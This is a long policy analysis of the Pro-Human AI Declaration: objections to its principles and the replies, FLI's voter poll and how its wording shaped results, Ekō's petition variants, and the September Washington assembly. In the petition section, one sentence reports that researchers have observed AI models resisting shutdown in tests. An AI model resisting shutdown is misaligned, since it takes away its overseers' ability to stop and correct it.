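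No endorser seems to have publicly withdrawn. All the organisations and individuals that Hardin named in the launch press release were still on the site in the spring. One less prominent person, Janet Vestal Kelly, was on an early version of the list but was missing from the Future of Life Institute's copy of 19 April. She may have asked FLI to remove her, or FLI may have found a mistake in the entry. Without a statement from either, her absence is not good evidence that she changed her mind about the Declaration.

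## Objections to the Declaration and the replies

Few people have criticised the Declaration by name. The leading AI companies, their trade groups, their investors and the White House's AI officials appear to have published nothing about it. Free-market think tanks, which usually oppose rules like these, seem to have ignored it too, though a passing remark on social media would be easy to miss. The only detailed criticism of the text is *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a short post on a forum for effective altruists, who use evidence to decide where their money and effort will do the most good. The post addresses only the principle on legal personhood for AI.

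The other objections come from debates over similar proposals. Critics raised some of these against FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and they apply to the Declaration because it repeats the statement's two conditions for lifting a ban. Others are general arguments against regulating AI.

### The companies' silence

The companies' silence is hard to interpret. Reporters at the launch do not seem to have asked them for comment, and companies had little reason to volunteer a response to a text with no legal force. Attacking it would also have drawn attention to ideas that did well in FLI's survey of voters. Meanwhile, the industry was spending heavily on the midterm elections and lobbying over bills that could affect it directly. None of this suggests that the companies agree with the Declaration. Mustafa Suleyman's endorsement is the only known response from the head of a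 large developer, and he has not explained it.

In late November an FLI newsletter appears to have gone out under the title "The misanthropic accusations are getting louder". The title is probably a pun on *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, rather than a complaint about FLI's own critics. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the statement, which came out the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. FLI publicised it the same day in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). FLI's summary of its newest newsletter lists the backlash against the share sale and the question "should AI have rights?", but no reply to critics of the Declaration.

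Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon both signed the statement against Anthropic. Verdon promoted accelerationism online as Beff Jezos, and the two need not agree on much else. The statement also criticises Anthropic for lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and an accelerationist could sign for that reason while opposing nearly everything in the Declaration.

### China and the ban on superintelligence

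The most familiar argument against banning superintelligence is that Chinese developers would not obey an American ban. The argument assumes that American and Chinese developers are in a race, and that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a large and lasting advantage. On this view, a ban would make the United States give up that advantage without becoming any safer, because somebody else would build the same technology anyway.

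Unnamed critics made a version of this charge against FLI in AFP's launch report. The industry has also taken the idea of a Chinese threat to a wider public. According to the AI newsletter Obsolete, marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread this idea on behalf of Build American AI, a group linked to an industry super PAC.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, disputed the assumption that the first country to build superintelligence would benefit. When he signed the October statement, he wrote that neither side "wins" by building something much smarter than itself that it cannot control. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post collecting the main arguments about the statement, also quotes Harris's evidence that the US and Chinese governments can cooperate. Harris said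 that President Xi had personally asked to add to his last meeting with President Biden an agreement to keep AI out of both countries' nuclear command and control.

This is a good answer if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but people who worry about China often think that their own side could control it. The nuclear example also doesn't fully support Harris's argument, because neither government had much to gain from letting AI launch its missiles. A ban on superintelligence would require both to give up a technology that their companies may badly want to build, and each would have to verify that the other had stopped.

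The Declaration does not specify whether the ban would be national or international, and it names no country, treaty or enforcer. The objection would apply fully to an American law passed on its own, but much less to an international agreement. It hardly applies to most of the other principles. A requirement to label AI-generated images, or to test a chatbot for its effect on suicidal users, would do little to help a Chinese laboratory reach superintelligence first.

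### Could scientists ever agree?

Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, objected in October 2025 to the condition of "broad scientific consensus". As Marketing AI Institute summarises his argument, nobody can prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. A ban that required proof would therefore either last forever or need an exception, a "sanctioned venue and institution" where approved researchers could build it. A consortium of governments would run that institution, so the ban would end up giving the most powerful technology to the organisations that are already the most powerful and have armies and police.

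Zvi reports that Sriram Krishnan, then an AI adviser at the White House, endorsed Ball's view and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. One of Zvi's readers doubted that any technology, from fire and the printing press to mobile phones, had ever met such conditions.

Ball's opponents disputed different steps of his argument. A commentator named Simeon replied that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can prove a technology is safe before they build it. Zvi doubted that anyone could prove superintelligence safe, but he wrote that the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most technologies, rather than to prove safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was surprised that the condition had caused trouble. He supposed that FLI had added it as a compromise to attract people like Ball, who said he would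 have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever.

Zvi's point is the most useful one for the Declaration, which requires consensus, not proof. Engineers can agree that a bridge will stand before anyone builds it, because they have a tested theory of bridges. Nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence, so consensus would be very hard to reach today, but research on weaker systems could make it easier. The coalition's wording also makes it slightly easier, since scientists would only have to agree that safe development "can" happen. But the Declaration does not specify which scientists count or how large a majority makes a consensus. That leaves room for a few prominent dissenters to keep the ban in place for decades, or for a panel that favors development to lift it quickly.

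Zvi also argued that if the ban's loudest critics were right that superintelligence was years away, a sensible version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime. This argument was easier to accept in 2025. By November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* described Anthropic and its rivals as racing to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If that description is right, the ban would apply to work already under way.

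A different principle may restrict the companies more. The Declaration would also forbid them to design AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve", with no condition for lifting the ban. The method that companies are now pursuing would therefore remain forbidden even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it. What the ban covers depends largely on the meaning of "autonomously". A laboratory where AI does most of the research but a person approves each new model could claim to comply.

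### Liability and useful products

The economic objection to the liability rules is that people use a general-purpose chatbot in far more ways than its developer can check. If the developer might have to pay for the harm, perhaps many years later, it will raise its prices or withdraw the uses most likely to end in court, including medical and legal questions. Cheap answers to these questions may be worth most to people who cannot afford a professional. Criminal penalties would make developers more cautious still, because executives can insure against damages but not against prison. Large companies can also bear these costs more easily than small ones, so the rules might strengthen the monopolies that another of the Declaration's principles opposes.

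Nobody seems to have made this case against the Declaration itself, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar general argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns that regulations often backfire, especially when a technology is changing quickly, and that they should impose "the least burden necessary to get the job done". He still believes that some government action will be necessary, and that there is a decent chance much stronger action will become justified.

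The usual reply is that somebody pays for the harm in any case. Without liability, the injured person pays, even though the developer is the one who can test and fix the product. The Declaration's rule is also narrower than the objection suggests. It covers defects, misrepresentation and inadequate safety controls, so a developer would not automatically have to pay whenever somebody followed bad advice. Tegmark told AFP that the Declaration makes clear AI has "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish", which answers the charge that FLI dislikes AI but does not address what the rules would cost.

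Both sides can use the comparison with medicines. People accept that testing delays some useful drugs because it also keeps dangerous ones off the market. But a drug stays the same for decades, while a developer may replace a chatbot within months, so a trial as long as a drug trial could outlast the product. The Declaration does not set the length of the tests or the result a chatbot would need to pass.

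The criminal penalties are easier to criticise because they would apply to executives "responsible for" the harmful system, and the text does not require intent, recklessness or even carelessness. On a literal reading, an executive who took every reasonable precaution could still go to prison after a disaster. A legislature could fix this by adding a few words, but those words would determine whether the penalty covered only reckless executives or every executive responsible for the system.

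### Too vague to become law

Several of the Declaration's principles could not work as laws because they don't tell people what they must do. Under "Genuine Value Creation", AI development should prioritise "solving real problems and creating authentic value", a standard no court could apply to a video app. Under "Trustworthiness", AI must be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests". Other principles are much closer to legislation. Lawmakers could require off-switches, or labels on synthetic images, once they agreed on some definitions.

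Ball objected to more than the missing definitions in the October statement. He argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". On this view, people agree because the text leaves out the unpleasant details of who will enforce the policy and with what powers. The same suspicion applies to the near-unanimity in New Orleans and to endorsers who may have agreed only with the "spirit" of the text.

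The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements in his exchange with Ball, which Zvi also records, arguing that they let people discover that many others share their concern and that specific plans can follow. Tegmark compared the ban on superintelligence to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters demanded a ban before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Randi Weingarten described a similar sequence for the Declaration, telling Nguyen that if the government will not act, people must force it to, and "you start with a statement of principles".

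Tegmark's comparison works best where supporters want the same thing and differ over the details. A reformer who wanted a minimum working age of 14 could vote for a law that set it at 12 and push for 14 later. The principle on child protection probably fits this pattern, but the one on AI monopolies probably doesn't, because a progressive who wants to break up large companies and a conservative who distrusts regulators may have no compromise that both would accept. The charge of vagueness is therefore fair for some principles and weak for others, and the coalition could best answer it by agreeing on the text of a bill.

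### Labels and free speech

In the United States, the labelling principle raises a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts allow many compulsory factual statements in advertising, such as health warnings, but are much more suspicious of them in politics and art. The principle makes no exception for satire, fiction or anonymous pamphlets. It also doesn't specify how much AI use requires a label, and a novelist might use AI to correct her grammar, rewrite a chapter or draft the whole book.

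The "Liberty" principle says that AI must not curtail freedom of speech, so it does not answer an objection about what the government might do. A better reply is that the labelling principle does not say who must apply the label. A law could require AI companies to build a mark into their systems' output and place no duty on the people who use that output. That would be easier to defend in court than a duty on every speaker, though companies could still argue that the government was forcing them to speak.

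Protecting children raises a related difficulty, because a company that must treat children differently has to find out which users are children. The Declaration does not mention age checks. Spitfire News reported that opponents of a Florida bill to require a parent's permission for children's companion-chatbot accounts included people who object to age-verification software and digital identity cards. Any law based on the Declaration's principles about children would probably meet the same opposition.

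### What "no AI personhood" forbids

The principle on personhood contains a rule for lawmakers, that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood", and a rule for developers, that these systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". Most of the argument about the principle comes from treating the two rules as one.

Legal personhood does not require a mind, since companies have it. In an essay for the Yale Law Journal's online Forum, Forrest describes it as a lever that people have used to control who gains or loses legal rights. Forrest treats the ethical question separately, and thinks sentient AI may deserve consideration that people have mostly reserved for humans. Many countries already protect animals from cruelty without making them legal persons. A legislature could likewise follow the Declaration's rule and still forbid companies to mistreat an AI.

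One practical reason to deny AI this status is liability. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *Tool or Colleague?* reports that hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against the idea. A company could abuse such a status by giving a robot a small bank account, letting it cause a large accident and telling the victims to sue the robot.

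*The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* suggests that FLI probably wanted to stop companies from avoiding liability like this, or else feared concentrated power. The post argues that neither reason justifies the rule, because lawmakers could put AIs inside legal structures such as "A-corps" and hold them accountable under existing liability and antitrust law. It calls personhood "a sledgehammer for a nail". The Declaration supports part of this criticism, because another of its principles already says that AI must not act as a liability shield. If lawmakers enforced that principle, victims could sue the company whatever the robot's legal status. But the post's alternative has a problem too, because an ordinary company is a legal person, and an AI that ran one could have much of what the Declaration is meant to withhold.

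The rule for developers is more unusual, because saying that nobody should design AI that would "deserve" personhood implies that some AI could deserve it. By contrast, legislators in at least nine American states have introduced or passed laws declaring that AI cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed theirs between 2022 and 2024, well before the Declaration. Anyone who agrees with those laws would find the Declaration's rule unnecessary, because it would forbid something impossible.

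The forum post interprets the rule as a call to avoid building sentient AI, on the disputable assumption that a sentient AI would deserve personhood. Mice are almost certainly sentient, but few people think they deserve to own property. Someone who thinks personhood also requires reasoning, or a sense of one's own future, could accept an AI with the feelings of a mouse and still support the Declaration. The post's title therefore makes a stronger claim than the Declaration's text.

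The Declaration's two rules on personhood work poorly together if a developer unintentionally creates an AI that deserves to be a legal person. Suppose a company trains a model for customer service, and years later scientists agree that it has the kind of mind that makes something a person. The company may not have broken the rule about design, because it never intended this result. Lawmakers would still have to refuse the model a status that it deserves by the Declaration's own standard. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, the ban on legal personhood has no conditions for lifting it. The Regulatory Review makes the same complaint about the state laws, which have neither an expiry date nor a mechanism for scientific review. FLI could reply that the coalition can amend the Declaration, and that such an AI could have strong protections without being a legal person.

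Some people at AI companies already take the possibility seriously. The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* quotes a passage from the company's constitution for Claude on how Claude should feel about losing its memory when a conversation ends. Without an agreed test of when an AI deserves personhood, neither Anthropic nor its critics can show whether the company is following the Declaration's rule for developers. The principle on deceptive identity, which says that an AI should not claim "experiences it lacks", has the same problem, because somebody would first have to establish which experiences those are.

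People who oppose AI personhood do so for very different reasons:

- Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* argues that AI is more like a tool than an animal. The Institute, which endorsed the Declaration, fears that personhood would remove the stigma from relationships with AI, reduce contact between people and harden attitudes towards people with disabilities.
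- *Legal Personhood of Potential People* includes an interview with a state legislator, Representative Brooks. He expects that AI may eventually have human-like features but says that "basic principles suggest they are not people", while "pre-birth entities are persons". The article finds this combination incoherent.
- Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

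Hendrycks's worry resembles one in the Declaration's preamble, which mentions "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The printed version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* links to *The Merge*, an essay on Sam Altman's blog, presumably as an example. Someone with this worry could believe that AI might matter morally and oppose creating such AI for that reason. The Declaration's wording is compatible with that position and with the view that AI could never be more than a tool, which probably helped the coalition agree on it.

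The forum post does not reject limits on artificial sentience, but suggests a better argument for them, by analogy with restrictions on human cloning and genome editing. In each case the new beings cannot speak for themselves, one party that goes ahead puts pressure on the others to follow, and large-scale use would be hard to reverse. The post objects that such a decision should come from international discussion and "not a bunch of Westerners in New Orleans". That description is fair, since nearly all the participants listed on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*'s event page worked for American organisations, and one of the few exceptions came from McGill University in Canada. Most endorsers from other countries signed after the text was final.

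### Present harms and stronger demands

Some AI researchers have long complained that FLI directs attention to imaginary disasters and away from people whom AI already harms. When FLI published its 2023 letter asking for a pause, some of the scholars cited in the letter criticised it, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the environmental impact and biases of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, has also described longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority, as "eugenics under a different name", according to a 2023 report on SpaceWar.

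These critics do not seem to have commented on the Declaration, and it gives them less to attack. Only one of its principles is about superintelligence, and many of the others deal with products that people use now. The meeting in New Orleans included staff of the Tech Justice Law Project and of Black in AI Safety and Ethics. But no principle mentions energy use, the environment, or bias against women or minorities, which are the subjects of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's endorsement partly filled this gap by adding a demand to protect workers' civil rights.

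Safety advocates could object that the Declaration is too weak. It has no deadline or enforcement mechanism, and it would let companies keep training larger models until one counted as superintelligence. No safety group seems to have rejected it on these grounds, and the campaign group Pause AI endorsed it. Zvi reports that Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly signed the October statement to avoid the narcissism of small differences, though he would have written a different one.

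Zvi's own doubts about public appeals are tactical. He declined to sign the 2023 letter but was glad it existed, and later decided he had been wrong to welcome it. For years, he wrote, opponents used the letter to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause. The Declaration carries a similar risk. A senator who endorsed it for child safety could face an opponent's advertisement saying she supports prison for AI executives.

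### Suspicion of the alliance

Alan Minsky predicted in March that nobody on the left or right would oppose the Declaration. He has been fairly accurate about the text, but less so about the people behind it. Later that month Humans First, an endorser, held a public meeting in a Manhattan church for about 75 people, from MAGA conservatives to progressive environmentalists. During the meeting David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, called the group "a censorship power play" in a post on X that has had more than 21 million views. Elon Musk shared the post and called the attached article "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

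Jordan Schachtel, the conservative writer who wrote that article, argued that effective altruists who want to slow AI down struggle to win over conservatives because their own donors and leading organisations belong to the Bay Area left. He claimed that members of the Center for AI Safety had therefore founded Humans First as a kind of Trojan horse and recruited Joe Allen to give it conservative credentials.

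Part of this was true. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the group's organisers, told NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First and given it an initial loan. The Center denied that effective altruists had influenced it, and wrote that the less influence they had on AI safety, the better. Allen said, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." He said he had worked on the subject for many years and any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. His answer addresses his own independence but not who paid to start the group, which a conservative supporter could fairly ask. The same question applies to the Declaration, since FLI organised the meetings, chose the guests and wrote the preamble, but FLI's role was public from the start.

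People on the left had reasons for suspicion too. Spitfire News reported that Humans First stressed that it was nonpartisan at the Manhattan meeting, while its social media accounts were full of its MAGA members. A month later, the group gave up on the alliance. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, it announced that it would become an organisation of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", led by the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer.

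Humans First had asked the left and the right to run an organisation together, with one budget and one public voice. The Declaration required only a signature, which is much easier to give and is weaker evidence of whether they could campaign together.

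## The opinion poll and the public petition

FLI chose the people who approved the Declaration in New Orleans, so their agreement is poor evidence of what other Americans want. As evidence of wider support, FLI can cite a poll of voters that it published with the Declaration and a public petition that Ekō runs. The poll is a much better guide to public opinion than the petition, although some of its questions favoured FLI's side.

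### What FLI asked voters

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, about three weeks after the New Orleans meeting. It drew them from web panels, whose members sign up to answer online surveys. The institute weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and responses to attention checks, such as questions about politicians who do not exist. Among the 95% who said they had voted in the 2024 presidential election, 48% had chosen Kamala Harris and 50% Donald Trump. The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a simple random sample of this size, because weighting counts some people's answers more than others'.

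FLI does not name the firm that ran its poll. Its description of the method is almost word for word the same as the one for a January poll by the AI Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that favours regulating AI. The institute conducted that poll itself, according to its report *New Polling* (2026). It may have run FLI's poll too, or the two organisations may use the same supplier.

The full questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), has three kinds of question about AI. Most of the headline results come from six questions that asked respondents which of two opposing statements they agreed with more.

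| Subject | More control over AI | Fewer rules | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Children and relationships | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| Liberty, personal data and legal status | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Legal responsibility | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| Overall vision | 80% | 10% | 10% |

For the result on superintelligence, FLI used a different kind of question, asking people whether they agreed with each principle without giving an opposing argument. On the superintelligence ban, 45% agreed strongly and 24% somewhat, for the total of 69% that FLI reports. Another 24% were not sure and 9% disagreed. The question did not define superintelligence, so some of those who were unsure may not have known what the word meant.

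### How the wording could move the answers

The two statements behind the 80% figure show the problem with this kind of question. The statement for control began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and went on to mention children, families, privacy and holding companies accountable for harm. The statement for speed began "AI progress should move fast, with freedom to build and deploy powerful systems." It also mentioned barriers, incumbents and narrow liability, and added that "markets should decide what works".

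FLI did give its opponents some real arguments, including that heavy rules protect established companies and reduce the benefits of AI. But it put them in business terms and mentioned children and families only in its own side's arguments. Someone from the industry might have written that AI can help doctors find cancers earlier, and that rules should address harms that have actually happened. More voters would probably have chosen that version, though only a test could show how many more.

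Each statement also combined many positions, so a voter who wanted strict protection for children and light rules for everything else had to accept one whole list or the other. This also weakens the 73% result on protecting children. The statement those voters chose also covered friendship, faith, safety testing and labels, while the opposing one defended AI tutors and companions for "users" without saying whether they were adults. A parent could reasonably want a chatbot to help her son with algebra but not to act as his girlfriend. The separate question on exploiting children, on which 77% agreed with FLI, is clearer evidence.

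FLI put the principle on honest descriptions of AI capabilities into the list twice, apparently by accident, with identical wording, as the 7th and the 33rd of 34 statements. Agreement fell from 83% the first time to 76% the second, and strong disagreement rose from 1% to 8%.

People are unlikely to have changed their minds about honesty in a few minutes. Many of the later statements drew similar levels of strong disagreement, including 8% who strongly disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children. Some respondents had probably got tired and were clicking without reading. If they saw the statements in the printed order, the later principles lost several points for reasons unrelated to their content, so small differences between principles mean little.

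### Why the press release has other figures

Hardin wrote in the launch press release that 83% agreed with "the most popular principle", that humanity must remain in control of AI, and that 77% agreed with the second most popular, a principle about the exploitation of children. But 85% agreed with a different principle, that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI systems.

The explanation is in the last question, where the Future of Life Institute showed people two principles and asked which they supported more. The results for the 33 principles average 50%, as they should if each figure is the share of pairings that a principle won. Hardin evidently took the ranking from this question and the percentages from the earlier one, without telling readers.

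| Principle | Agreed with it | Preferred it to another principle |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control | 83% | 70% |
| No exploitation of children | 77% | 69% |
| Humans can override AI | 85% | 66% |
| Criminal penalties for executives | 77% | 60% |
| Superintelligence ban | 69% | 43% |
| No AI monopolies | 69% | 33% |
| Democratic support for major changes | 66% | 30% |

The pairings are more informative than the agreement figures because they made voters choose between principles, whereas people can agree with every item on a list. Every principle got at least 66% agreement. When voters had to choose, they put principles on control and children well ahead of those on monopolies and democratic decisions. The superintelligence ban came joint 25th of 33. The 57% who preferred the alternative usually cared more about whatever FLI had paired with the ban, and did not necessarily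 oppose it.

FLI's summary of the poll left out the three principles with the least agreement: democratic support for major changes (66%), the professional duties of AI systems acting as doctors or lawyers (66%), and sharing AI's benefits broadly (67%). Even these had large majorities, so the omission makes the results look only slightly better than they were.

### What other pollsters found

Pollsters with no connection to the Declaration also found general unease about AI. A YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist, taken the week before FLI's survey, found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, while 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic firm, surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, 26% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In October, AP-NORC reported that most adults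 still thought AI was developing too fast.

The finding on human control is the best supported. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a person. 81% wanted AI and a human to do it together, 14% wanted only a human and 3% only AI. This is a harder test than FLI's because respondents had to assume that AI was more accurate. However, it concerns only one medical task, and a patient who wants a doctor to check a scan may have no opinion about off-switches for AI.

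Independent polls also found support for regulation in general. In a Fox News poll in the spring, voters considered AI regulation urgent and ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. But people who want rules are not necessarily hostile to the technology. In another Fox News poll, voters thought by 56% to 21% that AI hurts job creation, but when asked about its effect on their own lives, 30% said it hurts, 26% said it helps and 43% saw no difference. Blue Rose found 44% optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic. FLI's question, which offered a choice between human control and a race with few rules, left little room for such mixed feelings.

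Support for the superintelligence ban looks weaker. In June the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It paired most options with the strongest objection to them and tested several questions in more than one wording. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards both to no regulation and to a ban. The institute wants regulation, so it has an interest in the result, but it had little reason to make a ban look unpopular. The two polls do not quite conflict, since a voter could regard a ban that ends once scientists are satisfied as a kind of safety standard. But FLI's 69% does not show that voters would choose the ban over strict standards.

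FLI also understated the difference between the parties. It described support among Harris voters as "slightly stronger", but on the overall vision 89% of them chose human control, compared with 73% of Trump voters. That 16-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. Fox News also found a partisan difference, with Democrats and independents more negative about AI. FLI's broader claim still holds, because a large majority of Trump voters also chose human control. The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences on its own questions negligible.

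None of these polls can show that the Declaration changed anybody's mind, because FLI and YouGov both surveyed people before its release, when the public was already wary of AI. To measure an effect, FLI would have to repeat its questions and then separate the Declaration's influence from that of layoffs, chatbot scandals and other events in 2026.

### Ekō's petition against the billionaires

Ekō, whose slogan is "People and planet over profit", runs its petition on three websites. One is named after the Declaration, another is called *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), and the third is Ekō's own site, which has a shorter version of the petition. The target is one million signatures. According to Ekō, the people behind the Declaration asked it to help make this "the largest public campaign on AI in history".

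The petition has one of the clearest connections to the Declaration of anything that followed it. Ekō credits the Declaration by name, links to the full text and copies part of the preamble. Ekō also became an endorser. It was not on the list in April, but its logo was on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* by 19 September. The logos of UltraViolet and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which were also missing in April, were there too, so these two and Ekō may be the three organisations that joined between May and July. But the coalition asked for the petition, so it is part of the Declaration's own campaign and does not show that outsiders took up the text independently.

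Ekō's petition is very different in tone from the Declaration. Its main page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, opens with "Billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman", who Ekō says are using the whole world as a laboratory. Ekō warns that AI is putting everything at risk "just to make the rich even more filthy rich". In another version, *Pro Human Declaration*, it accuses tech billionaires of "infiltrating the highest levels of government" to keep AI unregulated.

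The Declaration's preamble names no person or company. It objects to power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines", a phrase that a conservative who distrusts the government can accept as easily as a progressive who distrusts corporations. Some of the coalition's conservatives would find Ekō's version harder to accept. Ekō also says that AI raises energy bills, a subject the Declaration leaves out. The difference is partly due to audience, because FLI's Anthony Aguirre used language similar to Ekō's in the launch press release, where he warned of "a handful of billionaires and their machines".

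The attack on billionaires may appeal more to Ekō's existing supporters than to voters in general. In FLI's poll, the principles about monopolies and shared wealth were among the least popular when people had to choose. But FLI did not ask about Musk or Altman, and criticizing named people may win more signatures than an abstract complaint about monopolies.

### What signers agree to

Ekō uses several versions of the petition, and they ask people to support quite different things:

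- On the main page, signers add their names to the Declaration, and a link leads to all 33 principles.
- On *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), they support five short phrases adapted from the titles of the themes, such as "Keep Humans in Charge".
- On *Say No To Reckless AI*, they ask governments and companies to protect human dignity, creativity, work and relationships, to hold AI companies accountable and to invest in technology that improves people's lives.
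- On *The Human Statement*, they sign a single sentence: "I support meaningful human control of powerful AI."

Only the main page clearly commits a signer to the ban on superintelligence. On one other page, Ekō prints the preamble and the whole first theme, including the ban, but the pledge underneath is the milder one about dignity and work, even though the button still reads "Sign The Declaration". A combined total for all these versions could therefore include many people who have never seen the principles, and it would be wrong to count every signer as a supporter of criminal penalties for executives or any other specific demand.

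Ekō also makes versions of the petition for online personalities to share with their followers, including one for Aaron Parnas, a lawyer who comments on the news on social media. The wording varies slightly. The standard *Say No To Reckless AI* opens by claiming that every powerful technology in history has had an off-switch, while a personality's version of *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) claims that every one has laws regulating it. It is unclear whether Ekō pays the personalities.

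Both versions also state that some of the most powerful AI systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped", but Ekō gives no example. Researchers have seen AI models resist shutdown in tests, but that is different from a company designing them to do so. The Declaration says only that developers must not build such systems, while Ekō claims that some already exist.

Someone also seems to have paid for advertising. A link to one version, *Real Life Beats Fake AI* (2026), carries tracking tags for Google video advertisements with the label "us_fli_aideclaration". The label suggests a connection with FLI but does not show who paid.

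*The Human Statement* relies on personal invitations instead. Each signer gets a link and passes it to three people. If everyone invited signed and found three new people, a chain that began with one person would exceed a million names in 13 rounds. In practice most people ignore such invitations, and the chain grows by itself only if each signer brings in more than one new signer on average.

### How many have signed, and who has received the names

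On 4 September Ekō gave the petition's total as 340,000 signatures, about a third of its target. This is a round figure, and the main petition page shows no count to compare it with. If it is roughly right, the petition has about two and a half times as many signatures as FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. Ekō also collected signatures for that statement, including 5,000 of an earlier total of 71,390.

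On 25 August someone posted a version of the petition on Change.org under the title *Sign If You Agree*. It had the same five themes and the same promise of the largest AI campaign in history, but showed only two signatures.

Video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, lead a rival petition, *#TeamHuman*. It makes a more specific demand, for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. It also asks Americans for a ZIP code so that each signature can go to the signer's representative in Congress. Ekō asks only for a name, an email address and a country, so it could tell a member of Congress how many Americans had signed but not how many lived in her district, which is the number most likely to worry her.

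Ekō promises to deliver the names to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives, and describes one million signatures as "a powerful public mandate". That overstates what the petition shows, because the signers are a self-selected group from around the world. On 11 November Ekō was still asking for help to reach a million before the delivery, and there is no sign that anyone had received the names by early December. Ekō has not said whether it will deliver them if the petition falls short.

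## The Washington assembly and the new coalition

Six months after releasing the Declaration, FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting in Washington. The same day, FLI and several partners launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body with more than 50 member organisations. The Assembly was a harder test of agreement between left and right than signing the Declaration, because its main speakers made specific demands of the government.

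### The meeting on 15 September

The Assembly took place on Tuesday 15 September 2026. The URL of the Reuters report contains the date 14 September because Reuters first published the story as a preview. That version, *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026), says that Sanders and Bannon "will" speak on Tuesday. Reuters seems to have added their speeches to the same page later, since Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) cites that URL for what they said. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026), published on the 15th, also gives Tuesday as the date.

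The Future of Life Institute counts "650+ leaders & advocates" at the meeting. Stan, citing The New York Times, reports several hundred. The two figures are compatible, though FLI may have included speakers, staff or people who registered but did not come. By either count, the Assembly was several times larger than the New Orleans meeting, which about 90 people attended.

FLI describes the Assembly as "building on" the Declaration, but the participants do not seem to have adopted a text of their own. None of the reports mentions a resolution, vote or pledge. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the all-day event was meant to persuade Congress to act faster on AI. The organisers ended their programme by promising "a space grounded in trust and collaborative problem-solving", which involves no specific commitment. Without a record of what the audience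 agreed on, the speeches are the best evidence available.

The speakers came from most parts of the Declaration's coalition. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), a preview for the news site Axios, listed Senator Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Randi Weingarten and several other labour leaders were also due to speak, as were the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Religious leaders on the programme included Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Another speaker was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had just lost a congressional primary in which AI safety was the central issue.

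Jacob Coxon, who had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic and had left the industry only days earlier, was also due to speak. Including him was a small change of approach for FLI, which had kept the AI industry out of the New Orleans meeting.

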